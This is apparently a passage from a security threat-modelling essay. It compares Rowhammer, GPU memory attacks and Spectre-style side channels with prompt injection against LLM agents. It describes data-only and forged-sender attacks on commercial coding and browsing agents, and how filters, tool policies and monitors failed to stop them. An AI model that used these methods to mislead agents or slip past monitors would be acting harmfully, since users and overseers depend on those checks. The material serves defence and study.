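That limit matters more for agents than for servers. The attacker who changed the login variable wasn't allowed to write to it, but a supplier is allowed to write the amount on an invoice. An invoice assistant that refuses every instruction it finds in data will still include an inflated amount in the total it sends.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this follows from first principles, because a model that acts on data must produce outputs that reflect the data. Their example is a tool description that includes sample calls. A malicious author can choose samples with harmful arguments for the agent to copy, even though the description contains no instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also expects separation to prevent many injections but not to solve the whole problem. Both papers point out that the no-execute bit remained a foundation of security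 even after return-oriented programming, so this limitation is no reason to give up on separation.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes two ways data without an explicit instruction can do harm. The data can end up in a tool's arguments or in the agent's answer, as when an agent copies a phishing link from a news page into an email. The agent's tendency to be helpful can also lead it to treat the data as its next task, even though the attacker never told it to. This second way makes it hard to define a data-only attack by wording alone.

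*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) instead defines injection by authority. Text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains an instruction. In one of the paper's cases, an agent must settle a refund from the shop's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer may describe the damage but has no authority to set the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than injection, and the agent could usually detect it only with independent evidence.

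The same distinction applies to the invoices. If the owner asks how much the suppliers have billed, each supplier is the authority on its own bill, so a check on sources won't catch an inflated invoice, even if it is fraudulent. If the owner asks how much the firm owes under its purchase orders, the correct amount is the one in the orders, and software can be built to take it only from them. Both false amounts would be data-only attacks, but a boundary can stop such an attack only if somebody has specified which source the amount should come from.

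Zhang and colleagues built 90 such cases, in which the agent works for a company, a software project or an online marketplace. The attacks left the task unchanged and tried to corrupt its result. Without a defence, they succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average across five models. The rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. False claims about the rules worked more often than direct requests for the harmful outcome (21.2% against 15.0%).

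These rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because every request either settled the disputed point or named the record or procedure that did. The two most closely examined models cited that authority in about 99% of the cases where they openly resisted an attack, and a hurried user may well not provide one. However, the models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

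### Forged senders and records

An attacker can also make the agent mistake untrusted data for trusted data. For example, an email tool might return a message together with the sender's address. The address is reliable because it comes from the mail service, but the model reads it and the untrusted message as one stretch of text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that untrusted text can make a model misread where that text ends and see a sender or record that doesn't exist.

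They tested this on products in use. In three web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, a product review could make the agent click a button the attacker chose, such as a purchase button, when the user had asked only for a summary of reviews. The programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI treated a stranger's comment as one from a project's maintainer and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. They also accepted malicious code because a false record indicated that they had already reviewed it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

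The maintainer case is a borderline data-only attack because the comment contained a command. But the user had asked the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, so the agent's only mistake was about who had written the comment. Asking the user for approval didn't help much, because the programming agents explained their actions based on the same mistake, which made a harmful command look like the maintainer's advice.

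Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Without extra defences, the benchmark's 935 ordinary instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the data attacks 49.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only the data attacks were new. New instruction attacks designed for this model might succeed more often. Still, the result fits Chen and colleagues' prediction that blocking one kind of attack makes the other more attractive to attackers.

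### Which fixes this affects

Most of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested did little against false data.

| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | What the defence missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% | All 108 attacks, since they didn't resemble the instructions it looks for |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% | Harmful actions that seemed to fit the request |
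| Fixed plan (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% | False values used in planned steps |
| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% | Fake entries in lists that the agent processed as a whole |
| Planner and reader without policies (CaMeL) | 25.0% | Wrong values that the reader extracted |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% | Values whose trust labels a software bug had dropped |
| Tool policies (Progent) | 22.2% | Arguments that the policy didn't restrict |
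| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0% | Nothing, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, against 86.5% with no defence |

The unpredictable field names work because an attacker can't imitate a label they don't know. They protected individual fields well and hardly affected ordinary work. But they didn't stop an attacker from inserting a false transaction into a list that the agent then totalled, and totalling lists is the invoice assistant's main job.

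Filtering out imitation markers is harder here than in StruQ, which has to delete only a few reserved tokens. Choi and colleagues found that models also accept rough imitations of the markers in ordinary data, so a filter has to remove many common characters. This damages web addresses and file names, and in one of their tests it lowered the share of correct answers when there was no attack from 81–85% to 68–72%.

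Fixes inside the model don't address false amounts, because a model that ignored every instruction in an invoice would still add up the wrong figures. Role tags, rotated embeddings and attention gates also usually don't separate a reliable sender's address from the unreliable message beside it, because both arrive in the same tool result. Choi and colleagues suggest training models to make that distinction, but they didn't test rotated embeddings or attention gates against their attacks.

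Filters that look for suspicious text have a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one that removes injected content before the agent reads it. The filter cut the success rate of direct requests for the harmful outcome to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Repeating the user's request after every tool result is easy to add and enforces nothing, but it lowered the overall attack success rate from 17.0% to 10.4% without making the agent less useful.

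Plans and tool policies limit the effect of false data only if they restrict the arguments of tool calls. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Progent lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, although it had more than halved the rate in tests by Choi and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose attacks that misuse a tool the task needs, usually by changing a value the agent has to look up. The correct value is hard to specify in a policy written in advance. In a closer look at two models, Progent and a similar system blocked fewer than 10% of the harmful calls the agents attempted.

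Data-flow labels blocked attacks best in both studies but also reduced the agent's usefulness the most. With policies written for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, CaMeL allowed 1.3% of attacks but completed only 13.3% of tasks when nobody was attacking. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent seldom got as far as acting. A policy that allows an untrusted total in an email, as in the FIDES version of the invoice assistant, also allows a false total.

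### Listing the actions that untrusted text can influence

The reviewer needs a list of every trusted action whose arguments can come from untrusted text. For each argument, the list should name the sources that can influence its value, the source that should decide it, and the component that enforces this. Zhang and colleagues recommend accepting each consequential argument only from a source with the authority to set it, so someone must first write down which source that is.

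For the invoice assistant, the email's recipient should come from the owner, and a check outside the model can enforce that. The amounts come from suppliers. Ordinary software could compare them with the firm's purchase orders and hold back any that differ, but if the firm has no purchase orders, the entry should list the amounts as unchecked. The body of the email needs its own entry if the model writes it freely, since a supplier's text could lead the model to include a false explanation or a link.

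Some arguments are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the final action. For example, the assistant has to decide which emails are invoices and which bills are still valid, and a hostile email can influence both decisions.

The list should also include honest errors. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) studies tools that return plausible but false results in a valid format, whether because of tampering or mistakes such as outdated summaries and wrong unit conversions. A check that the total is a number would accept all of these. If the invoice reader confuses dollars with euros, the accountant receives a wrong total even with no attacker involved.

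Some of the server attacks by Chen and colleagues changed input after the program had checked it. An agent could have the same problem if the owner approves an amount and the software then fetches the invoice again before sending the payment. The tool should receive the exact value the owner approved.

Finally, the reviewer should list everything that can write to the text or rules the system trusts, including saved notes, tool descriptions and policy updates. These are the agent's equivalent of the sensor's bootloader. If the invoice assistant is allowed to save a supplier's new bank details for later use, one false invoice could affect every payment that uses them.

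## Checking for memory faults that change permissions or models

Anderson's reference monitor and Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference both assume that hardware works properly. Code reuse and false data don't violate that assumption, because the circuits still work as designed. *Rowhammer* violates it, because repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in nearby rows. An ordinary program can cause this fault, whereas faults caused by altering a processor's voltage require control of the machine. Memory chips also hold the page tables, so a flipped bit can change what the processor allows.

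### How one row disturbs another

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell and arrange the cells in rows. Before a program can read or write anything in a row, the chip has to open the whole row by changing the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Cells constantly lose charge, so the memory periodically *refreshes* every row to restore the charge. In the chips that researchers first studied, each row was refreshed every 64 milliseconds.

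Repeatedly opening a row of memory cells makes some cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and their bits flip if they lose enough before the next refresh. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim (2019) give three possible causes, which at least two large manufacturers have confirmed as plausible. The changing voltage can disturb the neighbouring wire electromagnetically, charge can flow across unintended bridges between components, and energetic charge carriers can stray into the next row.

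Newer memory has smaller cells that hold less charge and lie closer together, so its bits tend to flip more easily. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite measurements in which the first bit flipped after about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in its successor DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power version.

*RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the same researchers' 2014 study, which introduced the problem to the academic literature. They tested 129 memory modules made by three manufacturers between 2008 and 2014 and found errors in 110. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. At the worst rates they measured, a two-gigabyte module would have 10 million errors. A short program without special privileges could flip bits on Intel and AMD machines just by reading memory. That violates two rules that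 all software relies on: reading changes no data, and writing changes only the address written to.

The errors were also repeatable. More than 70% of the affected cells flipped in all ten rounds of testing. An attacker can therefore find weak cells in advance and count on them later, which would be impossible with random errors such as those from cosmic rays.

### One wrong bit in a page table

Suppose an operating system divides memory into 32 numbered blocks, called frames, and lets a program use frame 20. The program's page table records this number in binary as 10100. The page table is in frame 16, which the program may not touch. If the middle bit of the entry flips from 1 to 0, the number becomes 10000, which is 16. The next time the program writes to its own data, the processor looks up the entry, which still permits writing, and changes the page table in frame 16 instead. The program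 can then give itself access to any frame.

In this example, the processor checked every access and applied the entry as stored. It could not detect that the entry no longer held the 20 the kernel had written. In Anderson's terms, the system always invoked the monitor, but the monitor was not tamper-proof, because its records were in memory that other programs could disturb.

A random bit flip would rarely help an attacker. The weak memory cell must be in the right part of a page table, and the corrupted frame number must point to a useful frame. In 2015, Google's Project Zero security team showed that this could be done on real computers. Mutlu and Kim describe how an ordinary Linux program corrupted an entry so that it pointed to one of the program's own page tables, which gave the program access to all physical memory and therefore kernel privileges.

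Project Zero's other exploit escaped from Native Client, a sandbox that inspected a program's code before running it. Bit flips turned safe instructions into unsafe ones after the inspection. The inspection was correct, but the sandbox relied on the code staying the same afterward.

Attackers can usefully corrupt data other than page tables. Mutlu and Kim also describe an attack between two virtual machines on one computer. To save space, the host kept a single copy of any page that both machines contained, and would normally have made a separate copy when either wrote to it. A bit flip does not register as a write, so the host made no separate copy and the victim kept using the corrupted page. The attackers weakened a public login key enough to work out the matching private key, and redirected the victim's software updates to a malicious source.

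### Refresh-based protection and its failures

Kim and colleagues examined seven remedies. They preferred one called PARA, in which the memory, each time it closes a row, refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability $p$. It keeps no record of which rows are busy. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no such refresh during $N$ openings is

$$\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^{N}.$$

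With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 139{,}000$, this is about $6\times10^{-31}$, and the measured slowdown was 0.2%. If a newer chip fails after 4,800 openings, the chance rises to about 9% at the same $p$, and a designer would have to raise $p$ to roughly 0.03 to restore the original margin. The protection therefore depends on an estimate of how sensitive the memory is, but anyone can use that estimate to calculate how well the protection works.

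Makers of DDR4 memory generally relied on a different method, *target row refresh* (TRR). The chip is designed to detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours. The manufacturers did not publish the details, so outsiders had to run experiments to find out how well it detected attacks.

TRRespass (2020) showed that the chip could track only a limited number of rows. Hu and colleagues report that the attack brought bit flips back on about 30% of modern DDR4 modules. Half-Double (2022) undermined the assumption that only a busy row's immediate neighbours are at risk. The chip checks for busy rows only at certain moments, and Blacksmith (2022) exploited this to produce flips on a wider range of modules, with up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. Phoenix (2025) extended such attacks to DDR5 memory, which also has error correction inside the chip.

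Each of these attacks let a program change data it had no permission to change and defeated a protection that had worked against earlier attacks.

### Attacks on graphics processors

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and page tables. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), from the University of Toronto, was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits in an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It produced no flips in an A100 server card or a laptop's RTX 3080.

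They could not say why those two cards resisted. The memory might be less sensitive or better protected, or the A100's built-in error correction might have hidden single flips, so the negative results did not show whether the cards were secure. The eight flips found on the A6000 also turned out to understate its vulnerability. Using better methods, Hu and colleagues produced an average of 129 flips in each bank (a subdivision of the memory chip), compared with GPUHammer's two. They tested 25 cards, and nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable.

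Three attacks published in 2026 used such flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables: *GDDRHammer*, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues). All three let an unprivileged program read and change all of the GPU's memory, and all three worked only with the card's optional error correction switched off. They differed in how they got from the card to the rest of the computer.

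| Attack | Cards on which it flipped bits | IOMMU protection | Access to the host computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Can be on | Administrator's command line (a root shell) |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | Must be off | Reading and writing all of main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Must be off | Reading and writing all of main memory, and a root shell in the RTX 3060 demonstration |

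A graphics card can read and write the computer's main memory directly. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts a device can reach, much as page tables limit programs. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's firmware. While it is off, an attacker who corrupts a GPU page table can reach any address in main memory. Turning the IOMMU on doesn't stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from taking over the card, but it prevents them from using the card to reach arbitrary data on the host.

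Reports differ on how far GDDRHammer goes. According to Heise's *GPUBreach*, the GPUBreach team says GDDRHammer doesn't produce a root shell, while Hu and colleagues call the machine completely compromised. The two statements probably describe the same result, since a program that can write anywhere in main memory can in principle obtain administrator rights, whether or not the researchers demonstrated that step. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams as saying their attacks reach the same goal through different levels of the page table.

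GPUBreach got past the IOMMU without disabling or corrupting it. The IOMMU lets the card write to certain buffers because the card has to exchange messages with its driver, which runs with kernel privileges on the main processor. The driver used the values in those buffers, including the length of a message, without checking them, much as someone might pay an invoice without checking the amount. A false length made the driver write outside its buffer, and the attackers used that error to gain administrator rights.

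Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted. They also found that some existing checks worked only in debugging versions of the driver, and NVIDIA's build process removed them from the version customers install. A reviewer who read the source code without looking at the build settings could easily have counted those checks as protection.

The danger these attacks pose is disputed. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600, but has sometimes paid $43,000 for flaws in Chrome. Heise infers from the smaller amount that Google doesn't consider the threat serious. The attacker does have to run a program on the victim's graphics card first.

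### Error correction and its limits

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. In the usual scheme, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the result differs from the correct pattern by one bit and from any other valid pattern by at least three, so the circuit can restore the correct one. If two bits flip, the result may be equally close to several valid patterns, and the circuit can only report an error. If three bits flip, the result can be one bit away from a valid but wrong pattern, and the circuit then flips that fourth bit and produces the wrong pattern.

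Kim and colleagues had already warned that such codes could not stop every Rowhammer error, after finding as many as four in one small block of data. On graphics cards, however, attackers produced so few flips that ECC stopped every attack up to and including the three of early 2026. ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory, and in tests for GPUHammer it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable types of card with ECC off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and The Hacker News repeated that advice in April 2026.

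That advice no longer suffices for the A6000. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), from the same Toronto group, produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA card with ECC off, approaching the rates Blacksmith reached on ordinary memory. Well under 1% of these flips fell close enough together to defeat error correction, but there were so many flips that the researchers still counted 387 double errors, which ECC could detect but not correct, and two triple errors, which it could not reliably detect.

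They then turned on ECC in an A6000. Their program caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stopped everything running on the card until someone reset it. A reset can take about 20 minutes in a data centre, which would make the card unavailable for more than five hours a day. This is what Saltzer and Schroeder called unauthorized denial of use.

The same researchers also obtained administrator rights with ECC on. In one version of the attack, which worked even with the IOMMU on, the ECC circuit miscorrected a triple error in a page table and carried on. In the other, which required the IOMMU to be off, the circuit detected a double error, but the card kept running the attacker's program for up to 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped it. The program needed less than one millisecond to change its privileges on the host. Finding suitable memory cells took about four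 days on a card with no other users.

Detecting the errors did not provide protection because the response came too late. An agent's monitor has the same limitation if it raises an alarm after a tool call has run. To enforce a boundary, the system has to hold the action until the check has finished.

The A6000 is the only card on which *GPUThor* demonstrates a root shell with ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes that result across four cards, but the researchers had rented the other three types from a provider that didn't let them turn ECC on. They also found no flips on any card they tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. That doesn't establish that those cards are safe, for the same reason that GPUHammer's negative results didn't.

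An administrator can watch the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. For lasting protection, they suggest stronger error correction and memory that counts exactly how many times each row is opened. *GPUBreach* also recommends attaching an authentication code to page-table entries. The hardware would compute this code with a secret key, so it could detect a corrupted entry no matter how many bits had flipped.

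### Whether an instruction hierarchy can have a fault

When a model treats a sentence in an invoice as its owner's request, something untrusted gains authority, as it can when a permission bit flips, but the cause is different. A Rowhammer attack changes a stored value without any instruction writing to it, and comparing the value with the original would reveal the error. A prompt injection can succeed while memory holds exactly the weights that training produced and the processor multiplies them correctly, because training produced a function that responds to this input by following the sentence. In Ye and colleagues' tests, rewording the text around a command was alone enough to make an attack far more successful, without any component malfunctioning.

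The usual remedies for faults therefore help little here. Error correction would find no errors, and running the same model on a second machine to compare answers would achieve little because both copies would tend to misjudge the text in the same way. Check bits work because they provide separate evidence of what the data should be. A model's internal state contains no equally independent record of who wrote a sentence, although software outside the model can keep one, as FIDES and CaMeL do.

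A rare memory fault is also harder to reuse than a rare model failure. Weak cells differ from one memory chip to the next, so an attacker has to search each card and, on most cards, may find nothing useful for days. All copies of a language model have the same weights, so wording that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

PARA shows that protection can depend on chance and still be strong. It refreshes rows according to a random draw that no program can influence, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing accesses cleverly. Its failure rate therefore holds for every access pattern, provided the estimate of the memory's sensitivity is right. A model's chance of obeying an injection depends on the text, which the attacker chooses, so a measured failure rate of 1% for a trained hierarchy applies only to the test cases.

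TRR is a better comparison for trained defences. It is designed to detect attacks from a program's behaviour, much as a filter is designed to detect injections from their wording, and it failed when researchers studied what it missed. This similarity doesn't prove that filters must fail in the same way, but it is a reason to discount tests that used only attacks that predate the defence.

Bugs in the software that carries trust labels are closer to real faults. In Choi and colleagues' test of CaMeL, for example, a bug dropped labels that the design had specified correctly. Developers can find such bugs by ordinary testing, and can limit the harm by making the system refuse any value without a label. A threat model should list these bugs separately from the language model's misjudgements. Those are part of its normal operation, so developers should measure how often they occur under attack.

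### Faults in a model's weights and code

Real memory faults can also damage the model itself. How much depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign bit $s$, a five-bit exponent $E$ and a ten-bit fraction $m$, which usually represent the value

$$w = (-1)^{s}\;2^{\,E-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

If the highest bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, $E$ rises by 16 and the weight becomes $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ times as large. A weight of 0.05 turns into about 3,277 and overwhelms everything the model adds to it. A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than 0.1%.

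Lin and colleagues demonstrated both outcomes in GPUHammer with five image-recognition models on an A6000. They made 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and reported the most damaging one. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. Models with 32-bit weights avoided serious damage, but only because none of the eight flips hit the corresponding bit.

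In this experiment the attacker and the victim took turns on one card, with ECC off. The attack also relied on memory-management software that quickly reassigns freed memory to the next program, which helped the attacker get the victim's weights into a vulnerable spot. Software that delays or randomises reuse would make the attack harder but use some more memory.

GPUBreach damaged a model without changing its weights. After gaining access to all of the GPU's memory, the attackers changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. An owner who compared the weights with a clean copy would have found no difference, so an integrity check also has to cover the code that runs the model. The fault that let the attackers change data also led to a loss of confidentiality, because they used the same access to read language-model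 weights and secret keys from a cryptography library.

People soon notice a model that gets everything wrong, but they might miss a subtler change. Lin and colleagues also cite research in which bit flips weakened language models' safety behaviour.

None of these experiments tested a fix for prompt injection, but they show which assumptions such fixes share. The role vectors of ISE and the gates in *Heads of Security* are numbers in the GPU's memory, like ordinary weights. Their reported results hold only if those numbers and the code that uses them remain unchanged. The same is true for a model trained with StruQ or SecAlign.

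Checks outside the model are less exposed because they normally run on the main processor and keep their rules in main memory. The guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus* should hold even if the model is damaged, but a damaged planner would void the guarantee in FIDES even if every label were correct. Neither guarantee holds if an attacker gains administrator rights on the computer that runs the check, as the GPUBreach attack did on its host. Developers can reduce this risk by running the policy check on a separate machine that accepts nothing but tool requests from the machine with the graphics card.

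Suppliers pose little of this threat to the invoice assistant, because the published GPU attacks required the attacker to run a program on the card, and a supplier can only send text. The firm most likely rents the model from a provider, so its developer should ask whether other customers' programs share the card, which type of memory the card has, and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. If customers do share cards, how they share them matters. GPUHammer says that NVIDIA's scheme for partitioning a card's memory between users should block its attack, because the scheme keeps different customers' data in separate banks, but GPUBreach lists the scheme's effect on its own attack as unknown.

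The developer should also ask the provider what happens to pending tool calls when the card reports a memory error. It is safest for the software to discard them and repeat the work on another card. The threat model should record the date of the provider's reply, because a new attack can make the reply outdated. An A6000 with ECC on had withstood every published Rowhammer attack until GPUThor.

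## Checking for leaks through side channels

A side channel reveals data without changing any stored values, unlike a memory fault. The data can leak through, for example, the time an operation takes or the size of a message. Processors leak this way mainly because they work ahead to save time, and the services that run language models leak partly because they reuse earlier work for the same reason.

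### Traces of discarded work

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles. Instead of waiting, a modern processor predicts what the program will do next and starts on it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, so the program behaves as though the extra work never happened. Researchers call this discarded work *transient execution*.

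The processor doesn't restore its caches, though. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret digit and then fetch one of ten values from memory, depending on the digit. The processor discards the digit, but the fetched value stays in the cache. That value is now a few nanoseconds faster to read than the other nine, so a program that can time the difference can recover the digit.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) and *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that a processor's wrong predictions can be harmful, although people had long thought them harmless because the processor undoes them.

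### Meltdown

At the time, operating systems listed the kernel's memory in every program's page table, which made it quick to switch between a program and the kernel. They marked this memory as off limits to ordinary programs, so the processor raised an error if a program tried to read it.

The Intel processors that Lipp and colleagues tested fetched the forbidden value and let the following instructions use it before acting on the failed permission check. They then discarded the value and the results, but the cache already held a trace of the value. An ordinary program could use this to read kernel memory without exploiting a software bug, at up to 503 KB per second (about half an hour per gigabyte) and with an error rate of 0.02%.

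The loss went well beyond the kernel's own data. Linux and OS X listed all of the computer's physical memory in the kernel's part of the table, so the attacker could also read other programs' passwords and files. Some cheaper hosting companies separated customers only by containers, which share one kernel, and Lipp and colleagues confirmed that a program in one container could read data from another. (A related attack, Foreshadow, read data from enclaves, which are meant to stay secret even from the computer's owner.)

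In Anderson's terms, the system invoked the monitor at every access and the monitor gave the right answer, but the processor had already used the data. The fix, a Linux patch called KAISER, left the slow check in place but removed nearly all of the kernel's entries from the page table that programs run with. Without an entry, the processor can't locate the kernel's data, so it can't use the data before the check finishes. Lipp and colleagues found that this stopped the leak, except for a few locations that x86 processors require every table to include. KAISER's designers had built it to hide the kernel's location, and it blocked Meltdown by luck.

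### Spectre

Spectre works even if every permission check takes effect on time, because the victim reads its own memory. Kocher and colleagues give the example of a program that checks that a requested position is within a 16-entry list before reading it. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the next one will be valid too. If it isn't, the processor briefly reads memory past the end of the list, which leaves a trace in the cache. The page table allows this read because the program has permission to read that memory.

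Spectre v2, another version of Spectre, exploits jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. The processor's *branch predictor* records where such jumps went before. Different programs shared this record, so an attacker's program could fill it with misleading destinations and make the victim briefly run a fragment of its own code that the attacker had picked. The idea comes from return-oriented programming, but this attack works even if the victim's code has no bugs.

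The Spectre demonstration program leaked about 10 KB per second, much slower than Meltdown, and an attacker has to adapt Spectre to the victim's software. But Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and KAISER didn't stop it. A version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, could read the memory of the Chrome process that ran it.

Chrome already gave web pages a deliberately imprecise clock to discourage timing attacks. Kocher and colleagues got around this by building a more precise clock from other browser features. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) lists several reasons why restricting clocks cannot be a complete defence. One is that an attacker can enlarge a tiny timing difference until even an imprecise clock can detect it.

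### Fixes for the branch predictor

Engineers have spent years trying to stop attackers from influencing the kernel's predictions, but most of their fixes protected only the part of the predictor used in the latest attack.

The first widely used fix, retpoline, replaced the kernel's vulnerable jumps with return instructions, on the assumption that attackers couldn't control how the processor predicted a return. In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi (2022) found that under certain conditions the processor predicts returns the same way as other jumps, and that an ordinary program could choose the predicted destination.

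Retpoline was slow, so Intel and Arm had built a faster fix into their hardware. Their predictors record the privilege level at which they learned each destination, and the kernel doesn't use destinations learned from ordinary programs. But the predictors also use the processor's path to a jump, and the hardware didn't separate that history by privilege. In *Branch History Injection*, also from 2022, Barberis, Frigo and colleagues used this shared history to steer the kernel to the wrong one of its own earlier destinations. Their research group, VUSec in Amsterdam, explained in *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Mitigations Against Cross-Privilege Spectre-v2 Attacks* that the hardware worked as intended but left more room for attack than its makers had assumed. Barberis and colleagues concluded that software defences such as retpoline would remain the only practical ones for the foreseeable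 future, but Wikner and Razavi presented their attack on retpoline at the same conference.

Intel then separated the history as well. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that even perfect separation would not be enough, because an ordinary program can influence which kernel code runs and so make the kernel itself mistrain the predictor. An agent that trusts its own summary of an invoice has a similar weakness. VUSec also found two hardware bugs that broke the separation.

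Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, attacked the privilege labels. Intel's predictors are updated with a delay, and the researchers used this delay to get an ordinary program's prediction labelled as the kernel's. The attack worked on six generations of Intel processors. Intel fixed the flaw with an update to the processor's internal software. In an announcement also titled *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel reports that the update had no measurable effect on speed in standard tests.

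| Attack | Assumption that failed | Reported leak of kernel memory |
|---|---|---|
| Retbleed (2022) | Attackers can't control the prediction of returns | 219 bytes/s on Intel, 3.9 KB/s on AMD |
| Branch History Injection (2022) | Separating the stored destinations is enough | 160 bytes/s on Intel |
| Training Solo (2025) | Only code outside the kernel can mistrain the kernel's predictions | Up to 17 KB/s on Intel |
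| Branch Privilege Injection (2025) | Each prediction carries the right privilege label | 5.6 KB/s on Intel |

The speeds come from different processors and programs, so they aren't a fair ranking of the attacks, but nothing in them suggests that successive fixes made leaks slower. In every case the attacker had to already be running a program on the victim's machine.

### Interrupt Injection

AMD's processors received a separate series of fixes. The one in use in early 2026, Safe RET, cleans the relevant part of the predictor immediately before every return in the kernel. On Zen 2 processors, this leaves only two instructions between the cleaning and when the processor uses the prediction.

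In *TONTOU*, MIT researchers Trujillo and Yan exploited that gap. A processor can pause almost any program to handle an *interrupt*, such as the signal that a timer has run out, and on Linux ordinary programs can set timers very precisely. Trujillo and Yan timed interrupts to arrive after the cleaning, and the kernel's routine for handling them then corrupted the predictor again. Engineers had thought of interrupts as noise at worst. The fix depended on nothing hostile running between the cleaning and the use, but nothing enforced that condition.

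The attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy on a Zen 2 machine running a current version of Linux with its default protections. At that speed, reading 1,024 bytes takes about three minutes, and roughly 80 of them will be wrong. Before reading anything, the program had to spend about nine minutes finding where the kernel was in memory. It found the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. So even a very slow leak can be serious if the attacker knows which few bytes to read.

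A fix went into the Linux kernel in June 2026, two months before the researchers published. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) says the flaw affects four generations of processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4, and attributes it to the way Linux implemented Safe RET. But The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the bulletin mentioned neither the fix nor a kernel version, so an administrator couldn't use it to check whether a machine was safe. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, has since listed the flaw as CVE-2026-68480 and rated its severity high.

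Intel's case is less settled. Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions on two Intel processors but did not read any secret data. Intel says in its response, *TONTOU* (2026), that its existing guidance covers the behaviour and that it plans no more. The Hacker News found nothing about interrupts in that guidance. The researchers believe a full attack on Intel is possible. They suggest cleaning the predictor a second time when an interrupt ends, which seems workable on AMD. On Intel, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*, this could make the attack more reliable, because the attack depends on the interrupt always leaving the predictor in the same state. A threat model that relies on an Intel processor should record the risk as an open question.

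### Cloudflare's late isolation

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript on Cloudflare's servers. To save time and memory, it runs many customers' scripts in the same operating-system process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. The page table separates processes, so it can't isolate scripts that share one.

Cloudflare knew that Spectre threatened this design. It stopped scripts from using a precise clock and, after a study in 2021, added a detector to move suspicious scripts into their own process. In August 2026, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* described how Schwarzl and Pedersen got past both protections on the live service. They used a clock on another server and read a secret from one of their own scripts at up to 12 bits per second with 99% accuracy. An earlier attack reached 120 bits per hour.

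The detector moved a script only after its current run had ended, but a run could last for hours, long enough for the attacker to get the secret. Meltdown's permission check and the error correction on NVIDIA's A6000 failed in much the same way, because they responded after the harm was done. The detector also judged the processor's wrong predictions relative to a measure of other activity, and the attack's network traffic raised that measure enough to make the script look ordinary.

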